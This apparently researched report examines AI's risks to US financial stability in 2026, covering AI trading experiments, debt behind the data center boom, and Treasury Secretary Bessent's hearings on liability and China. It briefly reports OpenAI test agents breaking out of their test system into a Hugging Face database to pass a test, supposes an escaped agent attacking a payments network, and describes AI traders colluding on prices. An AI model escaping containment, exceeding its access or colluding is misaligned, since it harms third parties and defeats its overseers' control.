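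Collusion is also a less direct threat to financial stability than herding. In the example, it leaves the price at $55 instead of $56.67, which is unfair to the investors who sell and makes the price less informative, but will not cause a bank to fail. Collusion might make markets more fragile if a shock resembled cheating and caused all the programs that had been limiting their trades to trade aggressively. But Dou and colleagues' main findings concern profits and price accuracy, not crashes.

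### What a laboratory market cannot show

Hansen and Lee's laboratory market leaves out most of what turns a fall in prices into a crisis. It has one asset, each trade is for one unit, and no trader has borrowed money. The market maker always buys at the calculated price, whereas real dealers pulled back in March 2020. A fund that lacks the cash to repay its loans may have to sell even if its model correctly predicts that prices will recover, and its sales may then force other funds to sell.

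Liu pointed out that the professionals in the human comparison played before 2009 and may not represent today's traders. He also asked how people and AI would perform together, since many firms are likely to use the technology that way. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that markets with both kinds of trader could behave unpredictably. A human trader might catch a model's mistake, or might panic and sell because the model's trades have started to push prices down.

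AI advice already appears to affect trading in real markets. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to influence trading decisions and market outcomes. Shared mistakes are therefore a danger even when people, rather than autonomous traders, make the final decisions. If thousands of people ask the same chatbot whether to sell, they may act alike. But the effect of an outage doesn't show that the advice makes investors herd.

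It will be hard to learn from experience how AI behaves in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that crises are too rare and too different from each other for machine learning to work well on them. A model may be trained on thousands of ordinary trading days but only a handful like those of March 2020. It could therefore perform well for years and then fail when its decisions matter most, and models trained on the same few crises could fail in the same way.

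Simulations can at least give researchers more crises to study. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) examines how groups of AI agents fail to coordinate and what might stabilize them, but the paper cautions that its results are not forecasts of real financial crises. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, no experiment had tested by October 2026 whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress. Researchers could adapt Hansen and Lee's design to test this by giving the agents debts and letting the market maker withdraw after heavy selling. They could then see whether agents that trusted their own signals on a calm day still did so when a wrong decision could bankrupt them.

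## Debt and share prices in the AI investment boom

Falling asset prices do the most damage when investors have borrowed to buy the assets, and the AI boom is increasingly financed with debt. FSOC addressed this danger in one sentence of its 2025 report, where it told financial firms to watch their exposure to AI companies whose valuations assume strong future earnings.

That sentence is about share prices and does not mention debt. Banks seldom own shares in AI companies and are much more likely to have lent them money. A lender loses nothing if a company's share price halves but the company keeps making its loan payments. The danger to banks depends mainly on how much AI companies have borrowed and how much lenders could recover if those companies failed.

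### How the borrowing grew in 2026

The largest technology companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. In 2026 their spending was on course to pass $800 billion and, for the first time, to exceed their operating cash flow. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, using data through early 2026, found that data center builders' investment nearly matched their operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Chipmakers were still paying for their own expansion.

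The builders borrowed more as their spending rose to match their cash. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest cloud companies with investment-grade ratings sold nearly $100 billion of bonds to eager investors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the five companies will sell $228 billion to $296 billion of bonds over the whole year.

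The Federal Reserve's next report, on November 13, added a section on data center borrowing that none of the five previous editions had (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Advanced computing accounted for less than 6 percent of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2023 and about 31 percent in 2026. Someone who buys a broad fund of investment-grade corporate bonds is now helping to finance the AI boom, perhaps without knowing it.

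Published totals differ because they include different things. The last row of this table is a Bank of England estimate, and the other rows come from the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Over $680 billion (all of 2023: $130 billion) | Public sales and some private ones |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion | Excludes private credit deals |
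| Debt of seven large technology firms | About $800 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Other commitments of the same seven firms | Over $3 trillion | Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees |
| Hyperscalers' total potential exposure | Just over $4 trillion | Debt and contractual commitments |

The $3 trillion, which attracted the most attention, includes more than $1 trillion of leases that the firms have signed but that have not yet started. The rest is guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it takes delivery. The Federal Reserve warned that these amounts are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. For example, a lease at $100 million a year for 15 years counts as $1.5 billion, but at an interest rate of 6 percent it is equivalent to a debt of about $970 million today.

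*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the figure from the seven firms' filings. Most of it was the firms' own leases and orders, and only about 4 percent was guarantees for other companies. This corrects the idea that the firms have secretly insured everyone else's debts, but they still have to pay their own leases if AI earns less than they hoped. The guarantees are also concentrated. Nvidia's largest, for a campus in Ohio, is for up to $105 billion, though Nvidia would pay only if a tenant became insolvent or defaulted, and the guarantee shrinks over 20 years.

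### A fall in share prices

A company's share price can fall by a much larger percentage than its expected earnings. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share next year and are willing to pay 20 times that, or $100 a share. If the forecast drops 20%, to $4, and investors lose confidence and pay only 16 times earnings, the share price falls 36%, to $64.

In May the ratio of US share prices to expected earnings was well above its historical median of 16, and the extra return investors demanded for holding shares instead of government bonds was near a 20-year low. By November the ratio was lower than a year earlier because earnings forecasts had risen, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. It was still above the median, but shares looked somewhat less expensive if the new forecasts were right.

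US public companies were worth about $83 trillion at the end of 2025. If their shares fell by 20 percent, investors would lose about $16.6 trillion, more than half of a year's economic output. Households would bear much of the loss through their shares, mutual funds and pensions, and many would spend less.

Banks would lose little at first, but the losses could reach them in two further steps. Hedge funds often buy shares with borrowed money, and their borrowing relative to their capital is the highest since the data began in 2013. A fund with $4 of shares for every $1 of its own capital loses 40 percent of that capital when prices fall by 10 percent. Its lenders may then make it sell shares, which pushes prices down further.

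In the second step, the damage spreads through the economy. The Federal Reserve described how disappointing earnings could lower share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*. AI investment has been an important source of US growth this year, so a sudden cut would also hurt builders, equipment makers and their employees. Some of them would then default on loans unrelated to AI.

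### Losses on data center debt

Suppose a data center is worth 100, and its owners paid for it with 20 of their own money and 80 of debt. If its value falls to 75 and the lenders have to sell it, the owners lose their entire 20. The lenders lose 5, or 6.25 percent of what they lent.

Lenders rarely share such a loss equally. If 60 of the debt is senior, meaning it is repaid first, and 20 is junior, the junior lenders lose 5 of their 20, or 25 percent, and the senior lenders lose nothing.

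| Value of the data center | Owners lose (of 20) | Junior lenders lose (of 20) | Senior lenders lose (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

A fall to 75 is less extreme than it may seem. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which becomes obsolete much faster than the building. If the building and its power supply keep their value, the equipment has to lose only about 37 percent of its value to bring the total down to 75. Lenders can protect themselves by requiring repayments that reduce the debt faster than the chips lose value. But if a new generation of chips arrives earlier than lenders planned for, the existing chips can lose value faster than the debt is repaid.

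A long lease also protects lenders. If a hyperscaler has rented the whole data center for 15 years and keeps paying, the lenders get their money even if the building would sell for only 75. This is why developers with weak credit can borrow so much. The Federal Reserve pointed out that such arrangements let a strong company support a weaker project without immediately affecting its own balance sheet. But the lenders then depend on the tenant, and can lose money if the tenant is a young AI company that fails or if the lease ends before they are repaid.

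Chipmakers sometimes support their customers in a similar way. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), they may guarantee the future value of the chips that a customer pledges as security for a loan. If a chipmaker guarantees that a set of chips will be worth $20 million in three years and they sell for $12 million, it owes the lender up to $8 million. The payment would probably come due when demand for chips was weak and the chipmaker's own sales were falling.

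Chipmakers and hyperscalers also buy stakes in their own customers. Representative Foster warned Bessent about these circular deals in February. According to the Federal Reserve, in a downturn the large companies could absorb losses that would otherwise spread through the financial system, or they could turn out to have far more at risk than their balance sheets suggest. They are more likely to absorb the losses if only a few of the smaller companies fail, because they can cover those losses from their profits. If many fail at once, the large companies lose customers as well as money on their investments and guarantees.

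High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier debt. A loss reaches each of them differently:

- **Bond funds** pass it straight on to their investors, many of them households. If the investors withdraw, the fund has to sell other companies' bonds as well.
- **Life insurers** must still pay their policyholders in full. About 37 percent of their assets were hard to sell in 2024, and the largest insurers have high debts relative to their capital by historical standards. An insurer that needs cash may therefore have to sell its safest bonds first.
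- **Business development companies** are funds that lend to smaller firms, often with borrowed money. Those that let investors withdraw had $306 billion of assets and $161 billion of investors' money, according to the Federal Reserve's May report. A 6.25 percent loss on their assets would cost the investors about 12 percent, but the funds' own lenders would be safe unless the assets lost more than half their value.

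The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, special financing companies, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them. If they lost 6.25 percent on all of it, they would lose about $62 billion. That is less than a third of the $219 billion of capital that, according to Representative Tlaib, a recent rule change would remove from the largest banks' subsidiaries. A 6.25 percent loss on the full amount is a harsh assumption, because some of this lending is to very profitable companies. But the banks would lose more if the boom ended in a recession, since their other borrowers would default too.

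The Federal Reserve examines these exposures in its annual stress test of large banks, but the test does not cover the insurers and funds that hold the riskier debt.

### Loans to software firms

Lenders can also lose money if AI works very well. Suppose a software company has yearly revenue of $100 million, costs of $70 million and interest payments of $18 million. If an AI product takes 15 percent of that revenue and costs stay the same, the company earns $15 million and can no longer pay its interest.

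This risk affects private credit most, as the Council heard in March. Bond investors noticed it early in 2026. According to Cook, spreads on risky technology bonds (the extra interest the borrowers pay compared with the government) rose after a large AI company introduced products aimed at the software industry. Spreads for safer companies barely moved, so investors were worried about particular firms rather than corporate debt in general.

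Investors in private credit also began asking for their money back. Most private credit funds lock investors in for seven to ten years, but about a fifth of the industry's net assets are in funds that let individual investors withdraw every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, investors in some of these funds asked to withdraw much more than 5 percent of net assets, and most managers paid out only 5 percent. Withdrawals from business development companies of this type exceeded new money for the first time since such funds began.

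The cap on withdrawals makes a run on a fund much slower than a run on a bank. If a fund takes in no new money and pays out 5 percent every quarter, it still has about 81 percent of its investors' money after a year. The cap also inflates withdrawal requests, because an investor who wants $5,000 and expects the fund to meet only a third of each request has a reason to ask for $15,000.

In May the Federal Reserve concluded that the risks to financial stability from further withdrawals "appear limited and manageable". The ten largest business development companies of this type had enough cash and bank credit to cover at least three quarters of net withdrawals at the 5 percent cap, and they could refuse all withdrawal requests if necessary. The Federal Reserve's industry-wide figures support this conclusion. Private credit loans totaled about $1.4 trillion, so software's 22 percent share is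 roughly $300 billion. If one in five of those software loans defaulted and lenders recovered half, they would lose about $30 billion, or around 2 percent of all private credit.

The conclusion is weaker for the borrowers. A fund that is saving cash for withdrawals makes fewer new loans, and a risky company may find no other lender when its old loan falls due. The pressure also continued into November, when the funds were still limiting withdrawals and losing more money than they took in, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. Using bank credit to pay investors also moves some of the risk back to the banks.

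### Bessent's dismissal of systemic risk

On October 21, 2026, Bessent dismissed the possibility that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Fears about AI spending were fueling a worldwide fall in technology shares at the time, and the fall continued the next day. Meta's shares plunged after its free cash flow turned negative, meaning that it spent more on operations and investments than its business brought in.

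The financial system coped with the October fall in share prices. The Federal Reserve, using information available up to October 28, still described the banking system as sound and resilient. This supports Bessent only modestly, because a few days of falling prices do not test whether data center developers can repay their loans.

John Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in an interview that he did not see "a bubble kind of situation", according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). He acknowledged that borrowing had increased but was "not as worried" about it for now, because companies with high earnings were managing it.

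Cook said that even if AI investment and borrowing met very ambitious projections, the country's debts would be unlikely to return to their pre-2008 peak. In May, the debts of US businesses and households were smaller relative to the economy than at any time since the early 2000s. They came to about $43 trillion, and the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt is equal to about 2.5 percent of that. But Cook warned that a sustained boom in borrowing could eventually become a concern.

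In *AI, the economy, and financial stability*, a November 2025 speech, Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, compared the AI boom with the technology boom of the late 1990s (Jefferson, 2025). The most reassuring difference is that today's largest builders are highly profitable. In its November 2026 report, the Federal Reserve agreed that hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow until this year. It also said that AI investment might soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s. The contrast with the late 1990s was therefore stronger when Jefferson spoke than it is now.

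The boom's size also depends on whether past or future spending is counted. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the data center buildout was less than half the size of the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of the economy. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the projects planned through 2032 would average about 3.6 percent of the economy a year, slightly more than half that peak. That would be larger than the country's canal, railroad or telecom booms. Houses also keep their value much longer than chips do.

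The critics worry less about the total amount of debt than about who would bear the losses. Subprime mortgages were also a small part of US debt before 2008, but they caused a crisis partly because heavily indebted firms held them and nobody knew which firms would fail. Barr said on November 16 that the opacity of AI financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because it is hard to know who bears the risk. The Bank of England also warned that joint ventures, special financing companies and circular deals could hide how risk is distributed.

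Market professionals have become more worried too. In the Federal Reserve's spring survey, 10 of 20 contacts cited AI as a risk, and the Fed's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* lists share valuations and debt-funded investment among their reasons. By the autumn survey, 20 of 23 contacts cited AI. The samples are small and the autumn answers also covered cyberattacks, so the surveys are a better guide to mood than to the probability of a crisis.

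The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants the government to act before losses appear. Its paper *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes rules to keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centers, and suggests that the government might force funds to sell those they already own. A limit on new purchases would protect pensioners with little risk to stability. Forced sales would be riskier because many funds would have to sell the same securities at once, which could cause the fall in prices that the institute fears.

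### Data that would settle the dispute

Bessent's view and Barr's concern are both compatible with the public figures, mainly because those figures leave out much of the private lending. The Federal Reserve's measure of new AI debt excludes one large class of private placements, and its count of outstanding debt covers only public debt. Data on who holds the junior debt and how much those holders have borrowed would be the most useful addition. Bessent is probably right that losses would be painful but contained if most of it is held by pension funds and insurers with little debt, but losses could spread if it is held by funds that depend on bank credit.

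A breakdown of the banks' $1 trillion would help for the same reason. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a developer with one tenant both count toward the total, but they carry very different risks. Regulators would also want to know how much of the money the banks have lent and how much they have only promised, because borrowers tend to draw on credit lines when other lenders pull back.

The timing of the hyperscalers' $3 trillion in commitments matters more than the total. If the commitments fall due slowly over 20 years, the companies can probably pay them from earnings even if AI disappoints for a while, but if a large part falls due by 2028, they may have to borrow more just when lenders are losing confidence. The rental price of older chips would give an early warning, since it shows whether the chips securing the loans are losing value faster than the borrowers are repaying them.

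Some of this work has started. Kevin Warsh, who had replaced Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, said on November 16 that its staff were modeling scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to a disappointment. The Bank of England is running an exercise on how private markets would respond to stress. It plans to publish an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter.

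## Bessent's return to the House in September 2026

Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee again on September 15, 2026, five weeks before he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed systemic risks. According to the website Legis1, this hearing was for the Treasury Secretary's annual testimony on the international financial system rather than on the Council, and it came during a global selloff of government bonds. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reported that AI still took up much of the hearing. Both Democrats and Republicans raised anxieties about it. American Banker, which published Williams's article, had devoted none of its live posts on the February House hearing to AI.

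In the week before the hearing, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan to slow the technology down. On the day Bessent testified, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, appeared together at a conference in Washington to demand policies that would restrain AI.

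### Superintelligence, open-source AI and China

Stephen Lynch, the Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed Bessent on explainability in February, asked about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Lynch argued that if nobody can control such a system, it may not matter whether good or bad people build it. Bessent replied that who builds it mattered a great deal, especially to him as the official who handles relations with China on AI. He called AI the most important technology of the century and said the United States had to keep its lead, according to Guancha's *美财长放话* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the South China Morning Post.

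Bessent's answer works for systems that people can control. When Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first, for example, it mattered who had built the model. But Lynch had asked about a system that no one can control, and American ownership would not help with that. Bessent could have replied that a careful developer is less likely to lose control, but then the developer's precautions would matter more than its nationality.

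Bessent also complained about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He called the word a polite scientific term for stealing and suggested that the United States could push back against China on this. The week before, three US security agencies had accused leading Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation baseless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, commonly use the technique. Both sides may be partly right, since a common technique can still break the rules of the company whose model is copied.

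Bessent had already said in July that the White House would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions on their makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The Treasury can impose sanctions itself, so he had more direct power over this than over most AI policy.

At the hearing, he also urged Congress to support more open-source AI, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he presented it as a key part of the competition with China. If the best free models are Chinese, businesses around the world may build their products on them.

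More American open-source models could also reduce many banks' dependence on a few AI vendors, a problem Bessent had not addressed in February. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer has an outage or goes bankrupt. The model also stays the same until the bank changes it, so the bank's test results remain valid. But if thousands of banks download the same model, they still share its mistakes.

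Open release also makes a dangerous model harder to contain. Bessent cited Mythos as a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it kept the model on computers it controlled. If a developer publishes an open model with the same abilities, criminals can download it the same day banks do, remove its safeguards and keep it. Bessent's support for open-source AI is therefore easier to defend for models that help with ordinary office work than for those that can find thousands of software flaws.

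### The argument over liability

On September 21, Bessent told CNBC that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". Pringle (2026) reports the interview and the dispute behind it in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10 percent, though he called the risk low. Bessent accused the companies of warning about this while asking the government to take over the liability. He called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

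Bessent gave the recent example of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. To pass the test, the agents broke out of their test system and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bessent said this was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", because people, not AI, were responsible for the risks.

The economic case for his position is that companies have more reason to invest in safety when they must pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million. If the company would have to pay for it, a $200 million safeguard that removes the danger is a good investment. If the government would pay instead, the company saves $200 million by leaving the safeguard out.

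The Council's legal purpose of promoting market discipline is based on the same reasoning. An AI company that expected protection from lawsuits would have a reason to take too much risk, as a bank does if it expects a bailout.

Liability works less well for the disasters that started the argument, and it would not work at all if AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. If the possible damage is $2 trillion, still with a 1 percent chance, the expected damage is $20 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to buy a $5 billion safeguard, even though the safeguard would be well worth the money to everyone else.

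Financial crises cause a similar problem. If criminals used an AI model to stop a large bank's payments, the bank might be able to sue the developer, although it would be hard to prove which model they had used. A securities dealer that had to sell bonds at a loss because the payments never arrived would have a much weaker claim. Many of the losses in a systemic crisis fall on firms like this dealer, which had no contract with the developer and never used its product. If the developer had to cover all these losses, it could go bankrupt and pass part of them on to its lenders. Court cases also take years, but a payment system has to restart within hours or days.

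The Hugging Face break-in is an easier case for Bessent, because the victim knew who was responsible and OpenAI is large enough to pay.

### The companies' side

The company leaders' requests, as Pringle reports them, differ from the one Bessent described. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and suggested they would need the US government's help to coordinate globally and make safety standards legally binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that there might be significant risk if the world and the companies carried on as before. He wanted governments to understand the technology and "put guardrails around" it.

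A binding standard can leave liability intact. Drivers who obey the speed limit, for example, can still be sued for careless driving. But Bessent's suspicion has some basis, because a company that has met an official standard can argue in court that it took reasonable care, and Congress could go further and make compliance a complete defense. He could have supported binding standards on the condition that victims kept the right to sue.

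"They can slow down any time they want to," Bessent said of the companies. Each company can, but one that delays its best model by six months may lose customers to competitors that don't. The public would gain little safety, since the competitors would release similar models anyway. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. Pringle argues that AI will probably leave only a handful of successful companies, which weakens the case for letting them regulate themselves.

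Bessent's advice also conflicts with his aim of staying ahead of China. If all the leading American companies accepted his invitation to slow down and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink. A slowdown that preserved the lead would require an agreement with China, which companies cannot negotiate on behalf of their governments.

### Alarmism

Bessent repeated his argument in an interview with Axios published on October 3. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he likened these executives to the fictional killer Hannibal Lecter asking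 someone else to stop him.

The criticism fits Amodei poorly, because he had published a plan three weeks earlier. It is fair for anyone who predicts a catastrophe and suggests nothing. Bessent could have argued that the plan was unworkable or would help China, but that would have been an objection to the quality of the solution.

He could be an alarmist himself when he talked about China. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A week before the September hearing, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). If he meant that literally, financial stability would not matter either, and a bank regulator who wanted to slow a risky use of AI would struggle to persuade him.

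### Talks with China

Bessent still wanted to cooperate with China on some dangers. At the Beijing summit in May, the two countries discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said China was interested in such talks because the United States was ahead in AI. International Business Times reported that he made a similar point to Axios in October, saying the United States would lose leverage in negotiations if it lost its lead. He added that "we have to be prepared for every occasion."

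On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed AI agents that escape human control, and cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups. Bessent told reporters afterward that the US had proposed regular talks and a system for notifying each other of AI safety incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

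A notification system could help the financial system even if neither country changed its rules. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese payments network. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate against American banks. A prompt warning could prevent that, and would give the network technical details it needed to stop the agent. But a government may not want to admit to a rival that it has lost control of something, or to reveal how it found out.

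It is unclear how far the proposal will go. Stan reports the United States still planned to propose a warning system in early October, which suggests the September offer was preliminary. Trump had said a week earlier that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

### The "AI czar" post

By September, Bessent's role in AI policy extended well beyond finance. He had warned the banks about Mythos in April, and he led the talks with China. In mid-September, Trump announced that he would appoint an AI adviser, or "AI czar". Bessent then became a frontrunner for the job, according to three sources quoted in *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026).

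Trump ruled Bessent out on September 25, writing on social media that Bessent did not want the job and was doing so well at the Treasury that Trump wanted to keep him there. The White House did not immediately name another candidate. International Business Times was still describing Bessent as a possible frontrunner on October 3.

Bessent therefore kept his influence over AI without a formal title for it. His clearest powers were still those he held as Treasury secretary and chair of the Council, and neither office lets him set safety rules for AI companies. He also had to work within the views of the president, who thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

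### Changes since February

Between February and the autumn, Bessent's main focus moved from the businesses and agencies that use AI to the companies that build it.

| Subject | February 2026 | September and early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Banks adopt AI gradually, leading to robust use | AI companies can slow down if they are worried, but the US must keep its lead |
| Legislation | Offers to help Congress keep the law in step with technology | Urges support for open-source AI and tells companies that want regulation to slow down |
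| Responsibility | Government and private firms work together | AI companies answer for the harm they cause |
| Main dangers | Attacks and scams by hostile states and criminals | China taking the lead, agents out of control, and cyber and biological attacks |

Bessent's view of legislation seems to have changed most. FedScoop reported his February offer to French Hill, but when Axios asked him about regulation in October, he told the companies to regulate themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Hill had asked about AI in finance and Axios about the most powerful models. Bessent could consistently support a sandbox for banks and oppose new rules for AI companies.

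Bessent did not withdraw his earlier remarks about gradual adoption by banks. His autumn remarks about speed concerned the development of new models, and a bank can adopt existing models slowly while their makers develop new ones quickly. But the faster the models change, the sooner a bank has to repeat its tests, so a cautious bank may fall further behind.

Bessent still preferred private action to new rules, as he had in his February statement. He now wanted AI companies to reduce their own risks, with the threat of liability if they failed. That threat gave them a stronger incentive than encouragement alone, at least for damage they could afford to pay for.

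### The Council's September meeting and the 2026 annual report

The Council met on September 29, two weeks after the hearing. The Treasury's summary, which Newsroom America republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*, does not mention AI by name. Its closest reference is to "technological innovation", one of the subjects of the quarterly monitor.

Staff from the household working group also told the members that families' finances were broadly healthy but that fraud was a persistent and growing problem. Bessent had warned in February that AI would let criminals carry out bigger scams, so AI may well have come up in that presentation. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC then described their recent efforts to simplify bank supervision and regulation. The summary lists no presentation by the AI working group, which had reported in July.

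This is weak evidence that the members neglected AI. The Treasury's summaries are short, and the minutes of earlier meetings recorded discussions of AI in more detail. Still, AI had dominated Bessent's hearing two weeks earlier, and the public account of the Council's next meeting did not indicate what its members thought about it.

The summary does not mention the 2026 annual report either, although staff had been planning it in July. The Council issued its last two reports in December, and its members approved the 2025 report on December 11, so the 2026 report had probably not appeared by December 5. It will be the natural place for the policy recommendations that the Treasury promised after the AI roundtables.
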